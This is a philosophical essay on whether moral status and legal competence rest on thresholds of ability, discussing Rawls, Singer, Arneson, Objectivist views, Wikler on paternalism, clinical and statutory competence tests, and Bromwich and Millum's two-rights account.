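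The circle shows that equal status can rest on unequal abilities, but not that moral status works this way. Points inside the circle also differ in their distance from the centre, and someone might think that moral status depends on that distance. Rawls gave two reasons for ignoring it. His theory does not call for maximising anything, so it gives no weight to differences in how much people produce or enjoy. He also appealed to reciprocity: "Those who can give justice are owed justice." Anyone who can understand and keep fair rules can take part in a fair society. Similarly, a contract binds and protects someone who only just understands it as much as it does the lawyer who drafted it.

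Reciprocity is a good reason to treat everyone above the minimum alike, but it gives no reason to protect someone who cannot give justice in return.

### Infants and people who never reach the minimum

Rawls included infants by counting their potential. He held that a being with the capacity for moral personality has the full protection of justice "whether or not it is yet developed". He thought this necessary to match the common conviction that infants have basic rights, which their parents exercise for them. He also thought the choice of principles should depend as little as possible on arbitrary accidents. He admitted that none of this was strictly an argument.

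Rawls wrote that people who permanently lack moral personality "may present a difficulty", but he did not examine it and assumed that it would not much affect his account. He claimed only that the two capacities are sufficient for equal justice and left open whether they are necessary. Even if they were necessary, he added, withholding justice from people who lacked them would be unwise in practice, because it would put just institutions at too much risk.

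Strictly speaking, Rawls accepted only part of the all-or-nothing criterion. He held that everyone above the line is equal, but he did not hold that those below it have no claim to justice. But near the end of the section he said that we do not seem to owe strict justice to creatures without a sense of justice, only compassion and humanity. He was discussing animals, but the description also fits a person who will never have a sense of justice. His practical warning does protect that person, but for the sake of institutions rather than the person.

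Rawls promised equal justice to anyone who could have joined the original agreement "were it not for fortuitous circumstances". This phrase plausibly covers a girl whose brain was injured at birth, since she would have developed normally without the injury. It less clearly covers a boy whose disability comes from the genes he was conceived with. If having those genes is a fortuitous circumstance, Rawls would need to explain why being conceived as a dog is not.

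Some animals may also meet Rawls's minimum. *Rawls and Animal Moral Personality* (2023) argues that some animals may have both capacities to a lesser extent than most humans. They pursue what they want, and research on social play and on reactions to unequal treatment suggests that some have a sense of justice within their own groups. The claim about justice needs stronger evidence, since an animal that protests when it gets less than its neighbour may just want more. But if the claim is right, Rawls would have to admit these animals or raise the minimum, and a higher minimum would exclude more people.

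### Singer's two difficulties

*All Animals Are Equal* (Singer 1986, first published in 1974) begins with the movements for racial and sexual equality. Because people differ in intelligence, moral capacity and much else, Singer took the demand for equality to be a rule about how to treat them, rather than a factual claim that they are alike. Under this rule, we should give the same weight to the similar interests of everyone our actions affect. He held that the ability to suffer or enjoy things is enough for a being to have interests. Unlike a stone, which has no interest in not being kicked, a mouse can suffer and so has an interest in not being tormented.

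Anyone who wants a stricter test has to deal with the overlap in rationality between humans and other animals. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had pointed out long before that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Singer generalized the problem in *All Animals Are Equal*. He argued that if equality rests on some human characteristic, it must be one that no human lacks, and any characteristic that basic will also belong to some animals. Infants will usually grow up to be rational, so Singer concentrated on people with severe and permanent brain damage.

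Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, answered the objection that nobody can fairly compare a dog's intelligence with a person's. He replied that if this is so, human minds are only different, not superior, and superior intelligence cannot be what gives humans a higher status.

Singer's other difficulty is about equality among humans. He asked how greater intelligence could entitle humans to exploit animals if it does not entitle one human to use another. He meant this as an argument for better treatment of animals, but anyone who thinks that reason does entitle humans to exploit them must also explain why it does not similarly entitle the cleverest people to exploit everyone else. This is close to the domination objection, but it applies even to a theory with no middle tier, so abolishing that tier does not answer it. An answer would have to explain why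 differences above the threshold do not matter.

In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), Singer used both difficulties against Rawls. Some people are very sensitive to questions of justice and others hardly notice them, so Rawls needs to say where the minimum lies and why there should not be grades of status above it. Small children and people with profound intellectual disabilities have no sense of justice. Singer called the appeal to infants' potential an ad hoc device for bringing the theory into line with ordinary moral beliefs. His criticism is fair, given how little Rawls claimed for that appeal.

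Singer also imagined a society that assigns status by intelligence test. People who score above 125 own slaves, those between 100 and 125 are free but may not own slaves, and those below 100 are the slaves of the top group. IQ scores usually average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so about 5 per cent of people would own the lower half of the population. Singer used the example to argue that opponents of racism and sexism must do more than point out that ability varies within every race and sex. That fact is no objection to the imagined society, which already sorts people as individuals.

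Singer concluded that we can reject a society that ranks people by intelligence only if equality does not depend on intelligence, moral personality or any similar fact. This conclusion is too strong, because Rawls could also reject that society. Nearly everyone with an IQ below 100 has a sense of justice and therefore qualifies for equal justice on his account. Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests has the advantage for people who do not qualify, because it counts their suffering in full.

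Equal consideration also has weaknesses. It is not a right, so large enough benefits to others can outweigh anyone's interests. Arneson suspected, too, that it leads back to inequality between people. Singer can prefer a child's interest in learning arithmetic to a rat's simpler interests because the child's is richer, but by the same reasoning a creative genius's interests may count for more than an average person's. How much more depends on what makes a life go well. Equal pleasures count equally whoever has them if only pleasure matters, but most people's interests will count for little if the highest intellectual achievements matter far more than anything else.

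### The argument from marginal cases

Singer's point about overlap is the basis of the argument from marginal cases. It shows that these four claims cannot all be true:

1. Every human being has full moral status.
2. No nonhuman animal has full moral status.
3. A being has full moral status if, and only if, its own rationality reaches a certain level.
4. Some animals reach any level of rationality that every human being reaches.

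If claims 1 and 3 are true, every human being reaches the required level. Some animals also reach it, by claim 4. Those animals then have full moral status, by claim 3, which contradicts claim 2.

The fourth claim is factual and hard to deny, since one human being with no rationality, such as an infant with anencephaly, is enough to make it true. The argument therefore does not depend on how many people with profound intellectual disability can reason. Replacing rationality with another mental ability does not avoid the problem. *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others* applies the same objection to language, intelligence and moral capacities, since some young children and some people with intellectual disabilities will lack whichever one a philosopher selects.

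One way out is to give up claim 2 and raise the status of animals. Tanner (2007), in *Animals, Moral Risk and Moral Considerability*, argues that if we think such humans count morally, we must accept that animals do too. Counting morally is less than full moral status, but the American philosopher Tom Regan went much further in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). According to Klein (2004), who criticises Regan's view in *The Problem of Animal Rights*, Regan held that individuals have inherent value, which they do not earn and cannot lose, and which is equal in everyone who has it, so Shakespeare has no more of it than a mass murderer.

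Regan argued that an individual has inherent value if it is a "subject-of-a-life", meaning that it has desires, a memory, some sense of the future and a welfare that matters to it. Many mammals qualify, and so do most people with severe intellectual disabilities. Regan concluded that farming animals for food and experimenting on them violate their rights, however great the benefits to humans.

Regan defended inherent value as the best explanation of our considered moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong, much as an astronomer infers an unseen planet from a star's movements. Klein thinks the idea is arbitrary. A more serious problem is that memory and a sense of the future also come in degrees. Regan dropped the requirement of rationality but kept a form of equality that ignores differences among those who qualify, so he too has to explain why having more of these abilities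 does not mean having more value. He did not treat being a subject-of-a-life as necessary for inherent value, which leaves the status of permanently unconscious people uncertain.

Another way out is to give up claim 1 and lower the status of some humans. Singer had asked scientists who experiment on animals whether they would use an orphaned infant if that were the only way to save many lives. If not, he argued, they were simply biased in favour of their own species. The utilitarian philosopher R. G. Frey discussed the same kind of case in a 1983 article on vivisection. He thought that the value of a life depends on its quality, and that some human lives have a lower quality than some animal lives. He also thought medical benefits could justify experiments on animals. Every justification he could find for these would also cover experiments on some severely disabled humans, and he reluctantly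 accepted the result.

Regan and Frey could agree that the four claims conflict and still disagree about which to reject. Klein, who wants to keep rationality as the basis of rights, says it seems wiser to revise a theory that permits something like infanticide. That is a good reason to reject Frey's conclusion, but it does not establish Regan's.

A third option is to change the criterion by giving up claim 3. Many writers on equality appeal to the capacity to suffer. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, suggests that they do so because human beings have this capacity whatever their other abilities. But animals suffer too, so this criterion also raises their status. To keep both claims 1 and 2, a philosopher must look beyond the individual's own capacities, for example to species or to relationships with other people.

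### Arneson and the problem of degrees

Arneson found the overlap between species less troubling than the differences among humans. He gave the name "Singer Problem" to the task of finding a principle that ranks humans above animals because of their mental abilities without ranking humans against one another for the same reason.

Kantian theories face this problem because they give every rational agent the same dignity, although people have rational agency to different degrees. Arneson compared this to a theory on which height determines moral status, taller is better, and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. Such a theory is coherent, but its defenders need to explain why someone seven feet tall does not rank above someone barely over six. Lockean theories, which give people strong rights to live as they choose, face a similar question. Robert Nozick, the best-known modern defender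 of such rights, based them on capacities that include rationality, free will and the ability to guide one's life by an overall plan. Since people have these capacities to different degrees, Arneson saw no reason yet why the more capable should not have stronger rights.

The comparison with height is a weak objection to some thresholds. A fairground ride may have a minimum height so that the safety bar fits, and a very tall rider has no better claim to a seat than someone who just reaches the mark. When a threshold serves a purpose like this, exceeding it by more makes no difference. Rawls can say something similar about the minimum needed to take part in a fair society. The comparison is a stronger objection to the view that rationality gives humans a higher worth than animals, because on that view more rationality should presumably mean more worth.

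David Gauthier's contractarianism does not face the Singer Problem because it does not start from equal status and so has no equality to explain. It holds that moral rules are the limits self-interested people would rationally accept on their own behaviour in return for similar restraint from others. What people get depends on how much they can help or harm others, and those who can do neither get little or no consideration. Arneson noted that some readers will see this as a neat escape from the problem, while others will think the theory has discarded something essential. It leaves a person with radical cognitive disability no better off than Hume's powerless creatures, who depended on the kindness of the strong.

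A thick boundary would help defenders of a threshold only with the problem that a very thin line lets a tiny difference in ability determine whether someone is a person. Arneson agreed that the line could be a broad grey area, with clear nonpersons below it, clear persons above it and uncertain cases in between. Suppose the line at 5 on the ten-point scale becomes a band from 4.5 to 5.5. Cleo, who scores 6, and Dan, who scores 10, are both still persons. It remains unclear why the band should be there and not higher or lower. Crossing this one-point band makes someone a person, but the four points between Cleo and Dan make no difference to their status.

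Arneson also looked for an ability that people either have or lack entirely. Harry Frankfurt had proposed that persons are distinguished by wanting some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. A smoker, for example, may want her wish to quit, not her craving, to determine what she does. Arneson imagined a deer that is briefly disgusted by its desire to graze and wants that desire to go away, but never reflects on the matter. The deer would have the kind of desire Frankfurt describes, but few people would think this made it a person.

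A Kantian might suggest the bare capacity to set oneself a goal as the threshold. Arneson replied by imagining a being that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once every ten years, and each time the goal is to have lunch now. If this capacity does not come in degrees, the being has it as fully as anyone. What seems to matter is the ability to choose sensible goals and weigh complicated reasons, which does come in degrees.

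One practical answer is to treat people equally because we are bad at measuring their rational abilities and are often prejudiced when we try. Arneson thought this answer deserved more attention but doubted that it could replace a belief in equality. We sometimes know that one person reasons much better than another and still think they have equal rights. Arneson ended without a solution, and thought utilitarianism had a modest advantage in not needing one.

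### Rand and the libertarian case for reason

Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand, links rights to reason. Kochhar (2010), in *More on Animal Rights*, explains that Rand saw a right as a moral principle that defines and approves a person's freedom to act among others. Klein, who like Kochhar wrote for the Atlas Society, an Objectivist organisation, argues that people survive by thinking and acting on their own judgement. Someone living alone can do this without rights, but other people can stop it by force, so anyone who lives in society needs freedom from force. Others have a reason to respect that freedom, because they gain more from trade and friendship with people who can think and act freely. On this view, animals have no rights because they cannot reason or trade by consent.

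The argument has strengths as an account of liberty. It explains why a person needs freedom of contract and a cat does not, and it partly answers Arneson, because a slow thinker needs freedom from force as much as a quick one. The appeal to trade supports equality less well, since some people have much more to offer than others. The argument also has little bearing on pain, since even a brilliant reasoner does not object to being burned mainly because it interferes with reasoning.

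Klein accepts that a theory is weak if it cannot answer the argument from marginal cases. He thinks children should have protection because they are developing into rational beings, but concedes that this does not cover people with severe lifelong disabilities. He suggests that these people might have some but not full rights, because they would be rational if they had developed normally, or because medicine might one day cure them and so make them "potential traders". He admits that nobody has yet worked out a theory of this kind.

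The hope of a cure is a poor basis for rights. If scientists found a treatment that enabled chimpanzees to reason, chimpanzees would become potential traders too. A person whose condition no treatment could change would not be a potential trader, yet might need protection even more than someone who could recover. Basing rights on normal development avoids this problem, but it means judging people by what is typical of humans, which abandons the individual test.

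Kochhar's answer is harsher. She writes that someone born with a severe intellectual disability, who will never function as "a rational and productive individual", does not have rights as others do. She condemns cruelty but thinks the law cannot forbid it without violating individual freedom. Taken literally, her view would leave such a person with no legal protection against cruelty, which is a very strong reason to reject the theory.

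Her exceptions are also hard to reconcile. She says that unborn babies have no right to life because their rationality is only potential. Yet she protects children because they will become rational, although a newborn's rationality is also only potential. She lets people who lose their reason in old age keep their right to life, even though many will never become rational again. She does not argue that having once been rational justifies keeping the right, though it may.

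Rand herself took a milder view. In *Ayn Rand Answers* (2005), an edited collection of her answers to audiences, she said that people with severe intellectual disabilities do not have the same rights as others, but have something like a right to protection as permanent children. She called this protection a courtesy to them as human beings. A courtesy is weaker than a right, because the recipient has no claim against someone who withdraws it.

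The libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan also based rights on moral agency, but he classified beings by what is normal for their kind. He argued that a human being who cannot reason is still a human being, just as a broken chair is still a chair. On his view, people with severe disabilities therefore keep human rights. The comparison shows that losing a function need not change what something is, but not that the thing keeps a status that depended on that function.

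Roderick Long, another libertarian philosopher, gives a fuller reason for treating a disabled human differently from an animal with similar abilities. He argues that something has gone wrong with a human whose mind works at the level of a cow's, but not with the cow. The human lacks the agency a human should have, and someone else can supply it by acting for that person. This explains guardianship rather well. The guardian exercises the disabled person's rights, and so gains no right to use that person for the guardian's own ends.

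But a guardian could also look after a cow's interests, so the possibility of acting on someone's behalf cannot by itself separate the two cases. The distinction depends on the claim that agency *should* be present in the human and not in the cow. For a person who could never have been able to reason, that claim must rest on what human beings are normally like, not on that person's own abilities.

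## Who may decide for themselves: tests of competence since 1979

A guardian exercises rights on another person's behalf, so any legal system that appoints guardians needs a way to tell which adults should have one. The American philosopher Daniel Wikler showed that one obvious way, comparing how well people reason, leads to a conclusion few would accept. His article *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979) is about paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good.

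### Wikler's puzzle

In the 1970s many American states restricted the rights of adults with intellectual disability, including some whose disability was mild. Depending on the state, a person whom a court had found incompetent could not marry, sign a binding contract or vote. Defenders of these rules argued that such people reason less well than most adults and are more likely to harm themselves through bad decisions. Wikler pointed out that ordinary adults also reason less well than very gifted ones. If better reasoning entitles ordinary adults to restrict people with mild disabilities, it should also entitle a gifted minority to control everyone else's finances and decisions about marriage.

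Cleo scores 6 on the ten-point scale and Ben scores 4. If a two-point lead lets Cleo overrule Ben, then Dan, who scores 10, has an even better claim to overrule Cleo.

Wikler answered that people are competent if they have enough ability to manage life's usual tasks, such as paying rent or deciding whether to have an operation, without serious danger to themselves. Their rank relative to other people does not matter. Someone who can read a lease and see that they cannot afford it can avoid signing it, and being brilliant would not make them much safer. If the usual tasks require a score of 5, Cleo and Dan can manage them, but Ben cannot.

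This threshold serves a purpose, like the height limit on a fairground ride, so it can explain why differences above the line do not matter. Extra ability can still be useful. Dan would probably invest Cleo's pension better than she would. Wikler's answer has to be that Cleo does well enough, and that this gives her the right to decide.

Some philosophers think the gap in competence between two people matters as well as the level. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, an article that compares paternalism with political rule by the wise, argues that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone, but that doing so is plausibly justified if that person's competence is low enough and the other person would do enough better. This view still protects Cleo from Dan, unless someone appears who is so able that her 6 seems low by comparison.

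### How hard society makes ordinary life

The weak point in Wikler's answer is that people decide how hard many of the usual tasks are. A tax return, for example, can be one page or forty. In a later essay, which Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes at length, Wikler observed that people with mild or even moderate disability may not seem slow to themselves while living on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. The majority arranges society to suit itself, which makes people who cannot keep up incompetent.

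President Kennedy's panel on intellectual disability had a task force on law, led by the judge David Bazelon. In their *Report of the Task Force on Law*, Bazelon, Boggs and colleagues (1963) had already noted that the demands people must adapt to vary between cultures and change with technology, and that someone could meet the definition of intellectual disability at one age and not at another.

A person can therefore lose competence without changing. If new banking and housing systems raise the score needed for ordinary life from 5 to 7, Cleo becomes incompetent even though her score is still 6. Glod suggests in *Soft Paternalism*, a libertarian essay, that agencies seeking larger budgets and firms paid to supervise people would press for a higher minimum score.

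The question is partly about fairness. Before asking whether Ben is competent to rent a flat, we should ask whether leases need to be so complicated, and how much inconvenience other people should accept to make them simpler. A plain-language lease would be a very small burden on landlords, but abolishing every financial product that Ben cannot understand would burden other people a good deal more. Someone who cannot understand any choice will still need another person to decide, however simple the forms are.

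### An enhanced majority

In a later essay, Wikler considered what would happen if only some people had their intelligence enhanced, by treatment or by engineering before birth. The enhanced might then arrange society to suit themselves, and "normals" would struggle in it as people with mild disabilities do now. Wikler concluded that the enhanced would be within their rights to restrict the rest of us for our own good.

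He seemed uncomfortable with this. He wondered whether we should always be suspicious of self-appointed guardians, or whether the arrangement troubles us only because this time we would be the ones under guardianship. The blog post that quotes him asks paternalists whether they would accept rule by future people with much better minds.

*Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* replies to Wikler that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people restrict normal ones. That is right as long as normal people are still competent, since having an enhanced neighbour does not make anyone worse at running their own life. But in Wikler's example, life has become harder. If the enhanced have built a world in which normal people cannot manage their affairs, the liberal principle seems to allow the restrictions.

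A better reply is that people who make life harder for others should offset the difficulty before they restrict anyone. For example, an enhanced majority that redesigned banking could keep offering a simple kind of account. Today's majority has the same duty to people with intellectual disability, so it would be inconsistent to demand this of the enhanced while ignoring it now. The duty concerns people's authority over their own lives, which is a separate question from whether enhanced people would have a higher moral status.

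### From general guardianship to single decisions

When an American court found someone incompetent, it traditionally gave a guardian power over nearly everything, including money, housing and medical care. A man who could not manage an inheritance might therefore lose the right to choose where he lived. Bazelon and Boggs wrote in the foreword to their report that some people with intellectual disability could function well in some areas but not others, and that the law should vary its responses accordingly.

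Over the next two decades, some states passed limited guardianship laws, under which a judge removes a person's authority only over decisions that the person cannot make. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* defended these laws while they were still new, arguing that they gave people more freedom without giving up the protection they needed. The article also argued that parents, professionals and legal advocates should share authority over the decisions a person could not make. Sharing authority makes it harder for one bad guardian to do harm, but it is not a complete safeguard. Carrie Buck had a guardian, a lawyer, an institutional board and several courts, and all of them let her sterilisation go ahead.

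Limited guardianship requires a test of whether a person can make a particular decision. Suppose a man with mild intellectual disability refuses a hip operation his doctor recommends. Under a diagnostic test, he loses the decision because of his disability, even if he understands the operation. Under an outcome test, he loses it because the refusal seems unwise, so he may decide only when he agrees with the doctor. Under a functional test, he keeps the decision if he can understand what the operation involves and weigh it against what he cares about. He could pass this test and still refuse because he hates hospitals. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, compared these approaches in 1995 and recommended the functional one.

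The outcome test is still often used in practice. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, Den Hartogh (2015) observes that doctors usually presume patients who accept treatment are competent and investigate only those who refuse. Some critics find this paternalistic. Den Hartogh replies that the alternative, examining everybody, would be far more paternalistic. He also thinks assessors may look at the actual decision as long as they consider the reasons for it and do not treat an unwise choice as proof of incompetence.

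### The four abilities

The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed the functional test most widely accepted in the United States, drawing on American statutes and court decisions, clinical experience and ethical analysis. According to Bromwich and Millum's summary in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (2026), a person is competent to consent if they can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate their situation and what each option would mean for them, and reason about the options.

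A woman with gangrene in her foot shows how these abilities differ. Her surgeon says that she will probably die without an amputation.

- **Communicating a choice:** She can tell the surgeon what she wants, by speech or some other means, and does not change her answer every few minutes.
- **Understanding:** She can explain in her own words what gangrene is and what the surgeon proposes to do.
- **Appreciating:** She accepts that this applies to her. A patient who can explain gangrene perfectly but insists that her own black foot is only dirty lacks this ability.
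- **Reasoning:** She can compare life without the foot with the risk of dying, in the light of what matters to her.

In 1997 Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague published an interview for measuring these abilities, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The interviewer describes the patient's own illness and the available treatments, asks the patient to explain them back, and then asks what the patient would choose and why. The interview takes about twenty minutes. The interviewer scores each ability separately, and the designers deliberately set no pass mark.

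They were right not to. How well the woman understands gangrene is a matter of fact but, as den Hartogh points out, whether she understands it well enough for her decision to stand is a value judgement. If the law required perfect understanding, hardly anyone would be competent to decide anything.

### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, sets a functional test for "capacity", its term for what philosophers call competence. Under section 2, a person lacks capacity on a matter if an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works, makes them unable to decide for themselves when the decision has to be made. The cause may be temporary. Nobody may infer incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from a condition that might prompt unjustified assumptions.

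Section 3 defines being unable to decide. It is enough that the person cannot do one of the following:

1. Understand the information relevant to the decision.
2. Retain that information.
3. Use or weigh it in making the decision.
4. Communicate the decision, by any means.

The relevant information includes the likely consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. People who can understand this information only when it is explained in simple language or pictures still count as understanding it. Remembering it for a short time can be enough. The Act also presumes that adults have capacity and forbids treating anyone as lacking it merely because their decision is unwise.

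Section 2 still contains part of a diagnostic test. Two men may be equally bad at weighing the terms of a loan, one because of a brain injury and the other because he is impatient. Only the man with the injury can lose the right to make the decision himself. The requirement protects people who are merely eccentric or careless, but it exposes disabled people to a risk that others with the same difficulty do not face. The UN committee on the rights of disabled people rejects all tests of this kind, including the functional part.

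### Who fails the tests

Before they designed the MacCAT-T, Grisso and Appelbaum measured how common impairment is. Their MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, published in 1995, tested hospitalized patients, 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each group with people from the community who were not ill, for a total of 498 participants. Everyone took tests of understanding and reasoning about treatment. Only the patients took the test of appreciation, because it asked about their own illness.

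| Patients | Number tested | Impaired on at least one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 75 | 52% |
| Major depression | 92 | 24% |
| Heart disease | 82 | 12% |

Nearly half the patients with schizophrenia therefore showed no impairment on any test, even though they were ill enough to be in hospital. A rule that judged competence by diagnosis would have wrongly excluded all of them. About ten of the heart patients were impaired, though hardly anyone would have thought to check them. The figures are more than thirty years old and describe performance below research cut-offs, not legal findings of incompetence.

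The same study shows that the number of patients found impaired depends heavily on which abilities a test requires. About a quarter of the patients with schizophrenia were impaired on any one of the three abilities, but about half failed when all three were required. The groups who failed each test therefore overlapped only in part, since complete overlap would have kept the combined figure at about a quarter and no overlap would have raised it to about three quarters. A court that requires only understanding will therefore find many patients competent whom a court requiring all three abilities would not.

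Moving the cut-off on a single scale can have an even larger effect. In 1963 the official American definition of intellectual disability covered anyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on an intelligence test and had trouble adapting to everyday demands. Bazelon and colleagues estimated that about 16 per cent of the population scored that low, though they noted that most of these people coped adequately and nobody identified them as disabled. In 1973 the professional association that wrote the definition lowered the cut-off to two standard deviations below average, and only about 2 per cent of people score below that. Roughly one person in seven no longer met the test-score part of the definition, though their abilities had not changed.

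Glod distinguishes accounts of competence that use a fixed score from relational ones that focus on percentiles. A percentile would be a worse threshold than a fixed score. If the law treated the lowest 3 per cent of adults as incompetent, 3 per cent would always fail, even if better schools had taught every adult to manage a household.

Assessors also have to agree on who falls below the threshold. In 1997 the psychologist Daniel Marson and colleagues asked five experienced physicians to judge videotaped interviews about consent to treatment. The physicians agreed on 98 per cent of judgements about healthy older people, but on only 56 per cent of those about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. A study published in 2005 by Ruth Cairns and colleagues had better results. Two interviewers separately assessed 55 psychiatric in-patients in London, guided by the MacCAT-T, and their agreement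 was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The structured interview probably helped, but the patients were different too, and people with mild Alzheimer's disease are especially likely to be near the threshold of competence. Agreement also does not prove that the threshold is right, since two assessors can share a standard that is too strict. Grisso and Appelbaum have worried that assessors would agree less if they also had to judge whether a patient's emotions were appropriate. Den Hartogh accepts that this may be true, but replies that if emotions matter to competence, assessors should not leave them out because they are hard to judge.

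### Whether riskier choices need more ability

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1990) that no single standard of competence suits every decision. They thought that the more a patient stands to lose from a choice, the more capable the patient should have to be, and the surer others should be that they are. A man with early dementia might be competent to refuse a flu injection but not insulin.

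Requiring more certainty that a patient is competent is much easier to defend than requiring more competence. If an examiner's scores can be wrong by half a point either way, a score of 5.2 leaves some doubt about whether the patient is above a passing line of 5. That score is good enough for a decision about a flu injection, but for insulin the examiner should keep the line at 5 and test again, perhaps on a day when the patient is less tired.

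Raising the threshold itself is more controversial. The philosopher Ian Wilks defended it in 1997 with the example of a tightrope walker, who might be competent to cross above a net but not without one. DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, rejected the sliding scale and disagreed with Wilks and with Buchanan and Brock. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, defended a version in which people must be able to acquire knowledge, choose means to their ends and revise a life plan. How well they must do these things depends on the risk, but once they have shown enough ability, they have a right not to be interfered with.

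The tightrope example does not quite support Wilks's argument. If the walker gets across 19 times out of 20, removing the net does not change her success rate, although it may be a good reason to stop her. Bromwich and Millum make the same point about a juggler who can manage three balls but not four. She fails with four because the task is harder, not because it is more dangerous.

In their medical example, a young woman with mild cognitive impairment has appendicitis. She wants the operation because she thinks it will save her life, which is correct and easy to understand. Her doctors also offer an extra X-ray to confirm the diagnosis. To decide about the X-ray, she would have to weigh a small chance of finding a mistake against the cost and a tiny increase in her risk of cancer. She cannot follow this, but she agrees because the X-ray sounds like a good idea. A risk-based standard could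 find her competent to decide about the X-ray but not the operation, even though she understands only the operation.

Buchanan and Brock could answer that she is competent to accept the operation, because accepting it is safe, and would be incompetent only if she refused. They accept that a patient may be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that this makes no sense, because someone who can give only one answer does not have a choice.

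Den Hartogh accepts Wicclair's objection but thinks it proves less than it seems to. A patient who lacks authority to choose between surgery and no surgery lacks it whichever she prefers. But the standard of competence could still be higher for that choice as a whole than for a choice among safer options. A patient might have authority to choose among options A, B and C, but lose it when someone adds a very dangerous option D.

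This saves a form of the sliding scale, but only by making it a theory of authority rather than ability. Den Hartogh thinks people should say so openly. He would drop the threshold and weigh several things together: how capable the person is, how harmful the decision would be, how much it matters by the person's own values, and how seriously overruling it would infringe their autonomy. This accurately describes what many doctors do. But competence alone would no longer protect anyone from paternalism, since even a very capable adult's choice could be overruled if it were dangerous enough. Wikler's gifted minority would then regain some grounds for overruling ordinary adults.

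### The capacity to value

Agnieszka Jaworska, a philosopher who has written about Alzheimer's disease, proposed a less demanding test in 1999. She thought the capacity to value matters most for autonomy. Her idea is close to Watson's distinction between valuing a thing and merely wanting it. Her signs that a person values something are that they think they are right to want it, their self-worth depends partly on achieving it, and they think it matters apart from how it makes them feel.

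A retired teacher with dementia may have forgotten most of her career and be unable to plan a bus journey, but she might still care a great deal about being useful to others, and someone else can plan the journey. Jaworska argued that autonomy consists in setting the principles for one's life, and that people can have it even if they need help to carry out those principles. Jaworska also pointed out that Alzheimer's usually damages the parts of the brain needed for memory and abstract thought well before those most important for valuing.

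This test would give authority to many people who fail a test of the four abilities. If valuing is also enough to make a decision final, it risks leaving them alone with decisions they do not understand.

### Consent and the claim against paternalism

Bromwich and Millum think that both kinds of test go wrong by treating competence as one right rather than two. The first is the power to change what others may do to you, as when your consent turns an injection from an assault into medical care. The second is a claim that others not overrule your decisions for your own good. Bromwich and Millum argue that the power to consent requires much less ability than the second right, whereas earlier writers assumed that the same abilities give a person both.

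They base the power to consent on the good of directing one's own life by one's values. Consent lets people form intimate relationships, give things away and accept medical care on terms that reflect what they care about. Only someone capable of valuing things can benefit in this way. A toddler who loses a noisy drum is frustrated, but in their view she has not lost the chance to live by her values, because she does not have any yet.

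The claim against paternalism cannot have the same basis. Directing one's own life is only one part of a person's welfare, so a paternalist can take it into account, find that the danger outweighs it, and step in. To rule that out, a person must be able to tell the paternalist that whether to accept the harm is their own decision. Bromwich and Millum think that people can do this only if they are capable of being responsible for what they do. This means acting voluntarily and being able to understand the relevant facts, apply them to their own situation, and reason to a decision based on their values. These requirements are nearly the same as the four abilities, but here they are the test for only one of the two rights.

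| Person | Can their consent be valid? | May others overrule them for their own good? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical toddler | No | Yes |
| Typical eight-year-old | Yes, for some things | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
| Typical adult | Yes | Not normally |

An eight-year-old can validly consent to buying a toy for $10.99. If the same child tries to spend $8,000 of savings on a gaming system, the shopkeeper should refuse and the parents may step in. Interfering with a competent adult's choice is normally impermissible, but Bromwich and Millum think that a minor interference may be permissible when it prevents a very grave harm.

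Bromwich and Millum's account also makes sense of a puzzling feature of English law. A fourteen-year-old whom doctors judge mature enough can consent to treatment without a parent, but if the same patient refuses surgery for a ruptured appendix, doctors may be able to operate anyway. Wicclair's objection makes this look incoherent. On Bromwich and Millum's account, the teenager has the power to consent but cannot yet take responsibility for dying, so the consent is valid but the refusal is not final.

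### Medhi and Donna Rayhons

Bromwich and Millum's main invented example is Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has just learned that he has leukaemia. He could join an early trial that adds an experimental drug to the usual treatment. The trial is mainly meant to find out how toxic the drug is. Medhi cannot remember the risks, and despite repeated explanations he is convinced that the drug will cure him. Nearly everyone would agree that he should not make this decision alone.

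Medhi has also given blood for many years and takes pride in helping others. He knows that a nurse will put a needle in his arm and take blood for other patients. This time the nurse offers him the choice of giving plasma. He cannot remember the difference long enough to compare the two, and just wants to give blood. Bromwich and Millum say that under the four abilities he is incompetent to consent even to giving blood, so someone else would have to authorise it. On their own account, his consent is valid in both cases. Nobody has a good reason to stop him giving blood, but the dangers of the trial are a good reason for someone else to help make that decision.

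The blood example is a weaker objection to the four abilities than Bromwich and Millum suggest. A defender can say that Medhi only has to decide whether to give blood, which he understands, and that the nurse made the decision too hard by adding an option he did not want. If she stopped mentioning plasma, he might well pass. Wikler makes the same point about society as a whole. Bromwich and Millum also concede that someone might work out a moderate test that used the same abilities for both rights, and they leave that work to those who want such a test.

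Donna Rayhons and her husband Henry, of Iowa, had both been widowed before they married late in life. She developed Alzheimer's disease and moved to a nursing home, where her face lit up when he visited. Henry said that she sometimes started sexual contact and enjoyed it. After one of her daughters raised concerns, the home's doctor decided that she could no longer consent to sex. Staff advised Henry not to have sex with her and recommended that the couple's physical contact be mostly limited to church on Sundays. Another resident later reported that they had had sex, which Henry denied. Prosecutors charged him with felony sexual abuse. A jury acquitted him in 2015 because the prosecution could not prove that any sexual contact had taken place.

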